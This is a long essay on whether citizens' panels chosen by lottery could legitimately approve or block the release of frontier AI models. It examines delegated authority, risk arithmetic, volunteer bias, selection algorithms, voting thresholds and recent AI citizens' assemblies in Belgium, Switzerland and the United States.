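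The law professor Ethan Leib suggests that juries may do better at narrow, structured questions than at open-ended lawmaking. On that view, a panel is better suited to deciding on a single AI release than to writing a whole AI statute, but this does not by itself give it a right to decide.

### Authority on loan from a parliament

The most promising argument derives the panel's authority from parliament, not from the lottery. An elected parliament has a right to make laws and may delegate limited decisions to other bodies, as it does with central banks and medicines regulators. If it may choose any suitable body, it may choose a panel selected by lottery, and the panel's vote carries parliament's authority.

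The philosopher Philip Pettit has made a similar proposal for criminal sentencing. Parliament would appoint a commission, representing expert opinion and the people as a whole, to oversee it. Pettit's concern is that after an offender with a light sentence commits a horrific crime, politicians can win votes by demanding harsher punishment, even if it would not reduce crime. Decisions about frontier AI could face similar pressure after a frightening incident. Lafont doubts that such a commission would give lasting protection. She thinks European countries are safe from campaigns to restore the death penalty because most of their citizens have settled the question for themselves. Informing a commission, she argues, leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before.

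Parkinson's main objection to panels is that people outside them have not authorized the members and cannot hold them to account. Delegation by an elected body supplies the authorization indirectly. Cohen observes that elected institutions authorized all of Landemore's modern examples. Landemore concedes this, but replies that parties and parliaments were also obstacles in those cases.

Accountability is harder, because members go home after the vote and nobody can remove them. Leib looks to the jury, whose members work under a judge's supervision, and suggests that panel members take an oath. There is some need for one, since when the 150 members of France's climate convention described their role, 35% said they spoke only in their own name and just 22 people claimed to speak for the public. The Equality by Lot blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) relies on an elected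 chamber instead. If every decision by a lottery-chosen chamber has to pass through an elected one, the public can examine it there and need not defer blindly. Voters can also punish politicians who let a bad decision stand.

Lafont doesn't think the power to revoke a delegation is enough to make it democratic. By that standard, she says, citizens who gave a dictator control of everything would live in a democracy as long as they could dismiss him later. Her comparison is a good objection to a statute that lets panels decide whatever they like about AI, but a much weaker one to a statute that covers a single kind of decision, lists the grounds on which the panel may decide, and lets parliament reverse the result.

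Lafont also leaves room for panels that share power with bodies such as courts, which already decide cases without asking the voters. She thinks such a panel may not make the system more democratic, but need not make it less so. Like a court, a licensing authority for AI would decide without asking the voters. Where no such authority exists, as in the United States, company executives decide, and the public already defers to them blindly in Lafont's sense.

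*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich 2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment, and would leave the task to existing political institutions. This is a strong objection to a panel that a company sets up without legislative backing, but a weaker one to a panel created by a licensing law, which would belong to those institutions. Even then, if a regulator can already approve models, the panel has to add enough to justify having it. It might add independence, since lobbyists have little time to cultivate people recently chosen by lottery.

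In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable. Seger and colleagues argue that democratizing AI isn't good in itself and is desirable only if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. A parliament that delegates to a panel should therefore explain what the panel will do better.

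The rules for a lottery-chosen panel also have to specify whose decision stands when the panel and parliament disagree. Landemore warns that adding lottery-chosen bodies without redefining the powers of elected ones could lead to "conflicts of legitimacy" and paralysis. She would transfer serious power to the new bodies. For a decision on releasing an AI model, it would be enough to set out in advance whether parliament can overrule the panel and by what deadline.

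### Panels that contest and alert

Lafont wants more panels, mostly to start arguments rather than end them. She describes three uses that need no right to decide, including a contestatory use and a vigilant use. In the contestatory use, a panel reaches a different conclusion from the public. People who already held the minority view can then show that a representative group adopted it after hearing both sides, and can press everyone else to look at the reasons. They might also submit the result to a court as evidence. In the vigilant use, the panel agrees with the public but the government is acting differently, which suggests that the political system isn't responding to the public.

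The anticipatory use of a panel concerns high-stakes questions on which most people have no opinion yet. Lafont mentions gene editing and secret trade negotiations. The panel identifies the decisions the public needs to know about, so that a wider debate can begin. This fits frontier AI well, because a company may be training a model with dangerous abilities months before anyone outside has heard of it. However, it requires the company to tell the panel about the model.

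### Accepting a catastrophe on other people's behalf

The arguments above treat a release as a decision that a later majority can reverse if it turns out badly. Suppose instead that a panel hears credible evidence of a 1% chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe that kills millions. Can a majority accept that risk for the people who voted against it?

Majorities often impose risks on dissenters, through roads, power stations and aircraft that fly over their houses. This is tolerable partly because the risks are limited, and partly because the losers can keep campaigning and may win next time. Lafont emphasizes the second reason. In her account of constitutional democracy, a majority can't settle questions of fundamental rights just by being a majority, and a losing minority can reopen the argument. People who have died in a catastrophe can't reopen it, and people who are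 not yet born never took part. So when a decision risks catastrophe, a majority vote gives the minority much less reason than usual to accept the result. This applies to referendums and parliaments as much as to panels.

Some scholars hope that a lottery would at least help future people. *How to open representative democracy to the future* discusses a proposal for a lottery-chosen chamber responsible for "legislating for the long term". Its members would not face re-election, so they might well pay more attention to the distant future than politicians do. But considering future people's interests does not mean that those people have consented to the chamber's decisions.

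Dissenters should not each have a veto, because one person in 50 million could then stop any technology, and stopping a technology also harms people. A patient who dies while a useful medical model waits for approval has suffered irreversible harm too. The case for treating approval and refusal differently has to rest on the harm each mistake would do and the chance of correcting it.

A rough calculation shows what matters. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing it if it is, *c* the cost of delaying it if it is safe, and *r* the chance that testing during the delay shows which it is. If the company would otherwise release the model now, waiting is better when

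*r* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If there is a 1% chance of danger and tests are certain to settle the matter, waiting is worthwhile when the loss from that danger would be more than 99 times the loss from delay. If the tests have only a one in five chance of settling it, the loss has to be more than 495 times as large. The deaths of millions would probably meet either condition if delay means a few months without a better general-purpose assistant. If nobody would learn anything during the delay, waiting only does harm.

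The formula suggests that a panel needs less authority to block a release than to permit one, although it does not specify who should decide. Parliament or another panel can lift a block later, and the block creates no new risk from the model in the meantime. Permission may be impossible to take back, particularly if the company publishes the weights. A sensible law would therefore require approval from both the panel and a regulator or parliament before release. Lafont accepts a similar gatekeeping role in Ronald Van Crombrugge's proposal for "citizen-initiated citizens' assemblies". Citizens choose the proposals, and only those that a majority of the panel supports go to parliament.

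A panel's decision to block a model still needs some justification. It binds the company and its would-be customers, who didn't choose the panel either, and a permanent block by a hundred people would be minority rule. The block should lapse after a fixed time unless parliament or a new panel renews it. Blocking a model can also sometimes be more dangerous than allowing it. If criminals already have a tool that breaks into hospital networks, and the new model is the best way to find and repair the weaknesses, then a panel that blocks it exposes other people to catastrophe.

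### A panel that disagrees with the polls

Suppose a government asks a panel of 100 whether a company may release a powerful model to the public. The members vote 70 to 30 for release. Polls on the same question show 60% of the public against release and 40% in favour.

Suppose 40% of the public favours release, but 70 members of a 100-person panel chosen by lottery vote for it. Chance can't explain the gap, because the probability that a random 100 people include 70 or more supporters is below one in a hundred million. Either the panel was not a fair sample or the process changed people's minds, and a survey of the members on the first day would help to show which. If 65 of them already favoured release when they arrived, their vote is poor evidence of public opinion. If 40 did, at least 30 changed their minds after hearing the evidence.

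The second possibility is the best case for the panel, and Fishkin's argument then applies in full. The panel's vote is good evidence that many people now against release would support it if they knew more. But the 60% have not heard the evidence the panel heard, and some would still be opposed after hearing it, as 30 members were. The poll isn't an authorization either. Elected governments often act against the polls, sometimes rightly, but voters can remove them afterwards. If the panel's vote is final, nobody whom the voters can remove has taken responsibility for the release.

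Seventy votes should not be enough on a matter that could end in catastrophe. The government can instead use the result as Lafont's contestatory panels would, by publishing the reasons that persuaded 30 people and giving opponents time to answer them. If opposition in the polls then falls from 60% to 45%, the reasons have persuaded people outside the assembly as well. If opposition doesn't fall, the members may have been swayed by something the public didn't experience, such as a likeable engineer, or hardly anybody may have read the published reasons. The polls alone won't show which explanation is right.

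A referendum would give everybody a vote, and would probably settle who had the right to decide, at least within one country. Voters can reject a panel's advice, as they did in Ireland in 2024, when they voted down two constitutional changes that had followed an assembly. They may also follow it without much thought. If a panel recommends releasing a model, a quarter of voters have no view and copy the panel, and the rest split 60 to 40 against, release wins with 55% of the vote. With the same split among the rest, release would win even if just over one voter in six copied the panel.

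Lafont shows how a panel can make a policy look more popular than it is, using a similar example in which uncritical followers raise support from 65% to 80%. Warren's defence would be that these voters had good reason to trust the panel, which is fair, because each of them freely chose to follow it. The losers therefore have a reason to accept the result that they did not have to accept the panel's vote. But 45% of voters still face a risk they rejected, so a majority that wants to go ahead has reason to release the model in stages that the company can reverse.

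When parliament votes on a release, elected members make the decision and the panel supplies reasons. If they approve the release, voters who disagree know whom to blame. If they refuse it, the panel loses nothing it had a right to, provided that the law gave parliament the last word. Politicians may still claim that the panel made the decision and they only confirmed it. A law could reduce that risk by requiring parliament to publish its own reasons and vote on the release, instead of letting the panel's decision take effect unless somebody objects.

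Suppose that the panel votes 70 to 30 to block the model. If 60% of the public is also against release and the government wants to allow it, citing the panel's vote against the government would be Lafont's vigilant use. Ministers could no longer dismiss public opposition as uninformed, because a group that had studied the technology also opposed release. Lafont's example is background checks on gun sales in the United States, which 85% of the population supported when she wrote in 2017 but Congress would not pass.

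If the polls show 60% in favour of release and the panel blocks it, the panel goes against a majority, and it is just as unelected and as far from public opinion as it was when it voted for release. But the block only delays release, say by six months, during which parliament can overrule the panel and the company can run more tests. People who wanted the model can still get it later. If hospitals need the model to stop an attack that has already begun, six months is far too long, and the law would have to let parliament lift the block within days.

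## Whether the panel resembles the public

Fishkin's argument for panels depends on a sample whose opinions match the public's before the briefing. Organisers can invite people at random but can't make them attend, and chance also affects who ends up on the panel.

### From 7,000 addresses to 40 members

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and drew up 20 proposals, including a new federal office for AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were recruited. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent each address a short questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether the recipient would join the assembly.

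Of the 7,000 people invited, 734 (about 10%) filled in the questionnaire. Only 177 of them were interested in joining the assembly and free on all four days, so about 2.5% of those invited were available for the second lottery.

The organisers of that lottery set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them. When a selected volunteer declined, they drew a replacement in the same way.

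| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more willing to come than other respondents, and people on the right were less willing. The second lottery overcorrected for graduates and only partly corrected for people on the right. The 8.1% is three of the 37 people who stated their politics, so one more or one fewer would have changed the share considerably. Jura got 20% of the seats and Neuchâtel 7.5%, which the EPFL AI Center attributes to refusals, replacements and chance.

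The table leaves out the biggest loss, the 6,266 people who never answered the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that short deadlines put some of them off, and that others did not feel familiar enough with AI. If the second reason is right, familiarity with AI affected who took part. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, but people who distrust universities are probably less likely to answer a letter from one.

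### Who agrees to come

Acceptance rates are low for other panels too. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) analysed an OECD database of panels. Among the 343 panels with a usable figure, the median acceptance rate was 4%, and nine in ten were below 11%. About half the entries in the database have no figure. The rates are hard to compare because organisers count different things. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate is therefore 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

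A low acceptance rate would not make the panel less representative if people refused at random. But the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, whose work Spada and Peixoto cite, found that people refuse because they avoid public meetings, feel politically incompetent or alienated, expect the panel to change nothing, or are busy. Giving the panel real power might persuade those who expect no effect, though Spada and Peixoto doubt that making panels a permanent institution would solve the problem. Compulsion might not solve it either, since jury service is a legal duty in America and juries there still overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

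Quotas can correct for education because organisers can ask volunteers about it and compare their answers with official statistics. Organisers can ask about trust in institutions and fear of AI too, but they can only compare those answers with surveys, which many people also refuse to answer.

Small differences in willingness to volunteer can reverse a result. Suppose 55% of the public favours a pause in AI development, and 4% of them volunteer when invited. The other 45% are keener on technology, and 5% of them volunteer. Supporters of a pause then make up 49.4% of the volunteer pool. A panel of 99 drawn at random from this pool has a 54% chance of starting with a majority against the pause. With 503 members the chance rises to 60%, because the larger panel reflects the biased pool more accurately. Quotas for age or region would help only if the people keener on technology were concentrated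 in particular age groups or regions.

The best available remedy is probably a quota for attitudes to AI. Organisers could put a question from a national poll on the registration form, such as whether AI is developing too quickly, and choose a panel whose answers match the poll's. Volunteers might lie, and volunteers who fear AI may still differ from other people who fear it. But organisers would at least know how far the panel's views differed from the public's on the first day.

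In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann found that involving a panel could make a decision process seem considerably more legitimate. Even a minor bias in the panel's membership substantially reduced that gain, and a larger bias could remove it.

Spada and Peixoto conclude that advocates should stop defending panels as miniatures of the public. One alternative they offer is the narrower claim that a lottery makes it hard for an organised minority to take over. Suppose a campaign or a company has 50,000 committed supporters in a country of 50 million adults. If organisers send 10,000 random invitations, about ten will reach those supporters. Even if all ten volunteer and only 4% of the other invitees do, the supporters can expect two or three of 99 seats. At an open public meeting, they could fill the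 hall. This protection from lobbies is a real advantage for a panel that rules on products worth billions, but it doesn't show that the panel speaks for the public.

### Quotas and equal chances

Quotas make the chances of selection unequal, which weakens Landemore's argument from equal chances. A plain random draw gives everybody the same chance but can leave out whole groups, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes. If a minority is 5% of the population, a random panel of 40 has a 13% chance of including none of its members.

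Suppose organisers invite 7,000 people, of whom 2,800 are graduates, and 140 graduates and 60 non-graduates volunteer. A panel of 40 that matches the public needs 16 graduates and 24 non-graduates, so a graduate who volunteers has an 11% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 40% chance. But graduates and non-graduates had the same chance when they were invited, about 0.6% (16 of 2,800 and 24 of 4,200). In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply the same correction to individuals. They estimate how likely each volunteer was to come forward and give the less likely ones better odds, but no weighting can give a seat to someone who would never volunteer.

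Just finding a panel that meets six or seven overlapping quotas is a hard computing problem. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, studied the volunteer pools of ten real panels. LEGACY, a program in wide use until then, filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas impossible to meet later. It usually found a panel, but it left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. In one pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, equal chances would have been 6.4% each, but at least one person had a chance of 0.03% or less. Volunteers with very low chances tended to have many traits that were already common in the pool.

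The LEXIMIN program chooses among whole panels instead of picking individuals. It builds a list of panels that meet the quotas and gives each a probability, making the lowest chance any individual has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It adds panels until no further panel would make the chances fairer, then draws one according to those probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%.

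Because LEXIMIN draws from a short list of panels, it can fail to represent traits that have no quota. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) removed one quota at a time, such as age, and calculated how often each method would still meet it by chance. In many cases the chance under LEXIMIN was zero, because no panel on the list had the right mix. Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, draws with equal probability from every panel that meets the quotas. It did better on this test but was less fair to individuals. Across 47 real lotteries, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, against 8.0% under LEXIMIN. For a panel on frontier AI, the most important differences between members may not be recorded on any form, so the extra randomness could be worth the loss of fairness. But it can't correct the pool if those differences affected who volunteered.

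An unpredictable draw also makes bribery harder, but in at least half of the 47 lotteries, at least one volunteer was practically certain of a seat whichever method the organisers used, usually because the quotas required someone with a rare trait. An outsider with the list of volunteers and the quotas could identify that person before the draw. Organisers can keep the list secret, loosen the quota or find more volunteers with the trait.

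Volunteers can also lie about their traits to improve their odds of being selected. Goldilocks, the method in Carmel Baharav and Bailey Flanigan's *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), raises the lowest chances and limits the highest. But in the 47 lotteries, it reduced the average highest chance only from 97.5% to 95.8%.

The draw can be public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, then watch lottery machines pick the three digits of the chosen panel's number.

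Members may also leave after the draw. At EPFL, 39 of the 40 completed the final questionnaire, but a panel that meets for months would probably lose more, and perhaps those with the least free time first. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) covers choosing substitutes in advance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) covers drawing a panel that should stay balanced even if some members leave. The mandate of a binding panel also has to define how departures affect the voting threshold. If a consent rule requires 66 votes out of 99 and ten members leave, the company needs the votes of 74% of those who remain.

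### Sampling error and the voting threshold

Even if everyone invited agreed to serve, a lottery would still produce some unrepresentative panels. Suppose 55% of the public would favour a pause after hearing the evidence, and that deliberation changes a panel just as it would change everybody else. In a simple random draw of 99 people, the number in favour will average 54.45, with a standard deviation of √(99 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 4.95. A majority against the pause requires 49 or fewer in favour, about one standard deviation below the average, which happens in about 16% of draws. With 503 members, it happens in about 1%.

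The table shows how often a random panel would vote for a pause, at different levels of public support.

| Public in favour | 99 members, 50 votes needed | 99 members, 66 needed | 503 members, 252 needed | 503 members, 336 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 84% | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 98% | 10% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% | 95% |

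If the public is evenly split, a panel will almost never reach a two-thirds majority for a pause by chance, even with 99 members. But requiring two-thirds would usually defeat a pause that 60% of the public wanted, and a larger panel makes that more certain. A two-thirds vote is therefore good evidence of broad support, though the public may still favour a pause if the panel falls short.

The effect of sampling error therefore depends on the power the panel holds. Suppose 60% of the public would oppose releasing a model, and 99 people are drawn at random. If the company needs 66 of them to consent, its chance of getting permission is less than one in a million. If it may release the model unless 66 of them veto it, the panel will stop the release only about 10% of the time. Given the earlier argument that permission is harder to undo than a block, permission should require a high threshold.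 A temporary block could require only a simple majority, preferably on a panel of several hundred people, since a panel of 99 too often sides with the public's minority when opinion is close.

Quotas hardly change these figures. A quota reduces sampling error only to the extent that the trait it is set on predicts opinion, and often the trait predicts it weakly. In the September AP-NORC poll, Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too quickly. With a gap that size, a quota making the panel half Republican and half Democratic would reduce the sampling error on that question by less than 3%.

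The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of the population supports a policy, support in samples of that size will range from about 45% to 75%. Several handbooks for organisers recommend requiring around 80% support for a panel's recommendations. Some defenders of small panels argue that if 80% of a panel is in favour, even an error of 30 points would leave a majority of the public on the same side.

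Requiring a supermajority protects against an unlucky draw but not against a biased pool of volunteers. If the public is evenly split and supporters of a pause are twice as likely as opponents to volunteer, two thirds of the pool supports it, and a panel of 99 drawn from that pool will reach 66 votes more than half the time. Spada and Peixoto add that the people who stayed away might have had arguments that would have changed everyone else's mind, so even a nearly unanimous panel could be wrong about what the public would conclude. They also worry that high thresholds favour the status quo. That may be an advantage when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, but companies will point out that it is still a bias.

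They also point out that members influence one another, so each panel is in effect a single experiment. One persuasive member or one poor facilitator can move the whole room, and adding more people doesn't remove the effect. Suppose this typically shifts a panel's support by five points in either direction (an invented figure, since nobody has run enough identical panels to measure it). If 55% of the public favoured a pause, a panel of 99 would have a majority against it 24% of the time, compared with 16% without these shifts. A single panel of 503 would do so 18% of the time, and five separate panels of 101, with their votes added together, about 6% of the time.

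Spada and Peixoto know of nobody who has combined independent panels in this way. Combining votes would be difficult if each panel wrote its own proposals, because the panels would vote on different ones. It is much easier for a release decision with fixed options. For a binding vote on a frontier model, five panels of about 100 would therefore be better than one of 500, if the organisers could recruit five sets of members and keep the panels from influencing one another.

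## Whether lay members can judge questions about AI

In an assembly of 100 people who match the public, few will have written software, and probably none will have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. To decide well whether a company may release a model, they have to learn the relevant facts, weigh what is at stake, and notice when the briefing's writers are steering them towards an answer. The case for lay judgment is strongest for weighing the stakes and weakest for noticing that kind of steering.

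### Facts and values in a release decision

Two of the quantities in the earlier calculation about delaying a release are questions for testers: the chance that the model is dangerous (*p*) and the chance that testing settles the matter (*r*). But how many times worse a dangerous release is than a needless delay (*k*) is largely a question of values, and an engineer's answer deserves no more weight than a nurse's. Rearranged, the calculation favours waiting when

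*p* > 1 / (1 + *r* × *k*)

Two members can disagree about whether to wait for tests without either being wrong about the facts, because they may judge the harms differently. If the tests have a one in five chance of settling the matter, a member who thinks the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay should want to wait when the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. A member who thinks it would be 100 times as bad should want to wait only when the chance is above about 4.8%.

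A convenor could therefore ask testers how likely the danger is and ask the panel how much risk it would accept. If all the testers' estimates lie between 6% and 10%, both members would wait, and nobody has to decide which tester is right. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, as they may well for a new kind of model, the members must choose whom to believe. Like trial jurors, they can ask who pays a speaker and watch how she responds to a rival's challenge. But they can't rerun the tests, and a fluent speaker may impress them more than she should.

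Lay people seem to learn when they are taught. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites studies that measured gains in knowledge among participants in deliberative polls, including a Danish poll on the euro. Panels on technology have not always put as much effort into teaching their members. The organisers of a Belgian panel on AI in 2024 deliberately left out how the technology works because the members' expertise "is social and human, not technological" (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). One member later abstained from a vote because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate, and another thought the panel knew too little about the economics of AI to write a separate message on it.

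A panel deciding whether to release an AI model could probably do so without knowing how a neural network works. It would need to know what the testers tried, what the model did and how often such tests miss a danger. This is similar to what jurors learn about a forensic test.

### How a deliberative poll measures change

Surveying people before and after a briefing shows whether their opinions changed, but those opinions might have changed without the briefing. Organisers of deliberative polls therefore often also survey a control group of similar people who receive no briefing and join no discussion.

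Suppose support for releasing a model falls from 55% to 41% among the participants. During the same weeks, criminals use an AI tool to shut down a hospital, and support in the control group falls from 55% to 50%. The organisers can attribute only nine of the fourteen points to the deliberation, whereas without the control group they would have attributed all fourteen to it.

Comparing participants with a control group requires large groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. If opinion is close to an even split, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' final answers is about plus or minus 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado, where only a very large shift would stand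 out. Tracking each person's answers from one survey to the next can narrow these margins, but 52 people is still a small sample.

Even in a large, well-controlled poll, the organisers can't tell whether the briefing, the experts or the group discussion changed people's minds, because participants get all three and the controls get none. Participants might have responded to the facts, to a likeable speaker or to each other. People willing to give up a weekend may also react to new information differently from people who only fill in a questionnaire.

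A deliberative poll cannot show that participants' opinions are better after deliberation than before. Organisers can check whether factual answers are correct, but they have no answer key for how much risk a society should accept.

### Panels on AI held by public bodies and universities

| Panel | Members and length | Question | Result | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian presidency of the EU Council, February–April 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and priorities for the next five years | Nine key messages | Meant to guide Belgian and EU policy |
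| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado | Proposals in Colorado's AI act | Opinions compared with control groups | Consultation |
| EPFL, November 2025 | 40 people, four days | Open: members chose the issues | 20 proposals | A "compass" for policymakers |
| European Commission panel on democratic resilience | About 150 people, three sessions over three months | How to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic | 23 recommendations | Will "inform" the Commission's work |

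Nobody asked any of these four panels whether a company should release or pause a frontier model, and no convenor had to follow the results. The panels show that lay people can discuss AI and write sensible proposals about it, but not that they can make that decision about a particular model.

The Belgian panel was the most closely documented. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, says it chose the subject and organised the panel itself. It did not want detailed policy proposals. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped run the panel, writes in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members produced a vision of what is and isn't desirable instead of a list of recommendations. Their messages, which they approved almost unanimously, included using AI to help workers without replacing them, keeping a human in the loop, and having the EU take the lead on global agreements.

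According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), politicians, companies and a Belgian foundation received the messages on 25 May 2024. The panel came too late to affect the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. In a statement carried by Press Club Brussels Europe, the presidency admitted that some gap remained between the members' concerns and the Act, particularly over deepfakes and the environment. This resembles what Lafont calls the vigilant use of a panel, except that the convenor itself pointed out the gap.

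The Stanford poll came after the legislation too. Colorado's legislature passed its act in 2024 and later postponed enforcement from 1 February to 30 June, according to Government Technology, while the state was still negotiating over disputed parts of the act. Participants discussed algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing, and the liability of the companies that build or use them. The act does not deal with generative AI, so the poll did not cover the kind of frontier models a release panel would consider.

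The members of EPFL's assembly proposed fairly forceful measures, including a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules, and a label guaranteeing that a human made a work. In a survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but none of their 20 proposals deals with training or releasing a powerful model. They had four days for the whole subject and chose their own issues, so the omission doesn't show that they would have refused to judge a release.

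The Commission's panel on democratic resilience drew members from all 27 EU countries. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists AI alongside media literacy, social media, inequality and several other topics, so members probably had little time for AI.

Britain has had smaller or looser exercises. Connected by Data, a campaign group, held a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, and Davies (2024) noted in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the Belgian messages matched its findings. It is mildly reassuring that two panels with different organisers reached similar conclusions, though agreement is easier on broad messages than on a yes-or-no decision. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, used deliberative research, polls and a call for evidence for its commission on AI in health care, according to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI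 in Healthcare*. None of the other bodies comes as close to the power to authorise products, but the research only informs the regulator's future rules.

A one-day event in Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, business, universities and the wider public. They were stakeholders, not a random sample. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, their main request to the British government was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

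The closest question to one about release came from a survey of voters in one congressional district. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports that pollsters asked whether new AI programs should have to pass a government-designed test before release. The question was about a general rule and did not require voters to judge a model against the test.

### Who chooses the experts and the question

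Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who study European politics, attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they conclude that both panels built support for policies that the institutions had already adopted under heavy lobbying from technology companies. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning creating an illusion that an institution is acting on behalf of the public.

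The wording of the questions limited what members considered. The Commission asked its 150 members what should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether Europe should invest in them. The Belgian organisers asked about the further development of AI, and Petit and Oleart think this made its development seem inevitable. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to ask a panel what conditions a company should meet when it releases the model. Members could deliberate carefully for three weekends, and most could oppose release without anyone recording it.

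The choice of experts matters as much. More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart found no critics from trade unions or data rights campaign groups among them. One of the seven people on the oversight committee worked for Microsoft, as did two of the speakers and experts on the presidency's own list. The organisers gave no initial briefing, but they shared a list of books, films and television series that included *Blade Runner 2049*, *Black Mirror*, and books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division.

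Petit and Oleart's most serious finding is that the organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the selection of speakers for the final weekend to "re-balance" this. The organisers were reacting to members' opinions rather than correcting a one-sided set of speakers, which would have been proper. Petit and Oleart say that none of the earlier experts had attacked AI directly.

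The presidency reports that members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, while their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this as confirmation that panels transform people's attitudes. There was no control group, so the figures can't show whether members' views changed because they learned more, because they were steered, or because the news changed. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which on its own would suggest that the panel was relaxed about jobs, but the members' own text warns of rising unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions.

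Petit and Oleart probably overstate how well the result suited technology companies. They describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment, low taxes and public–private partnerships. But the members also wrote that a monopoly in AI gives a few companies too much power and affects democracy, and suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for retraining. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and rely on interpretation as well as records. Their account of who spoke and when the organisers changed the speakers is stronger evidence than their reading of the final text.

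EPFL's assembly shows a milder version of the problem. Professor Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which convened and partly funded the assembly, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have been right. In the final questionnaire, they rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence of neutrality because members who had been skilfully steered would also have thought the organisers neutral. On average, members also left with a more favourable view of AI, as the Belgian members did, but neither assembly had a control group.

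A company seeking approval for a model worth billions would have far more reason to influence the briefing than a Belgian ministry or a Swiss university had, and it would know more about the model than anyone else involved.

### AI as a source and persuader

Members will also want to ask a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues compared how chatbot conversations and earlier deliberative polls affected people's opinions. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. The questions on chatbots came from a forum that Meta sponsored. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each talk to one of six AI models released in 2025. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

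The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the model had changed their views. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the association was statistically significant for both the general policy questions and the chatbot questions. The association did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic probably caused the change. The six models had very similar effects.

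This is mildly good news for a panel whose members use AI to inform themselves, but an association across 65 questions does not show that a chatbot will move people the right way on any one of them. The similarity between models suggests that no single company's model was pushing users in its own direction. It also means that consulting a second model would do little to protect against a bias they all share, and a shared bias is plausible on the question of whether AI companies may release their products.

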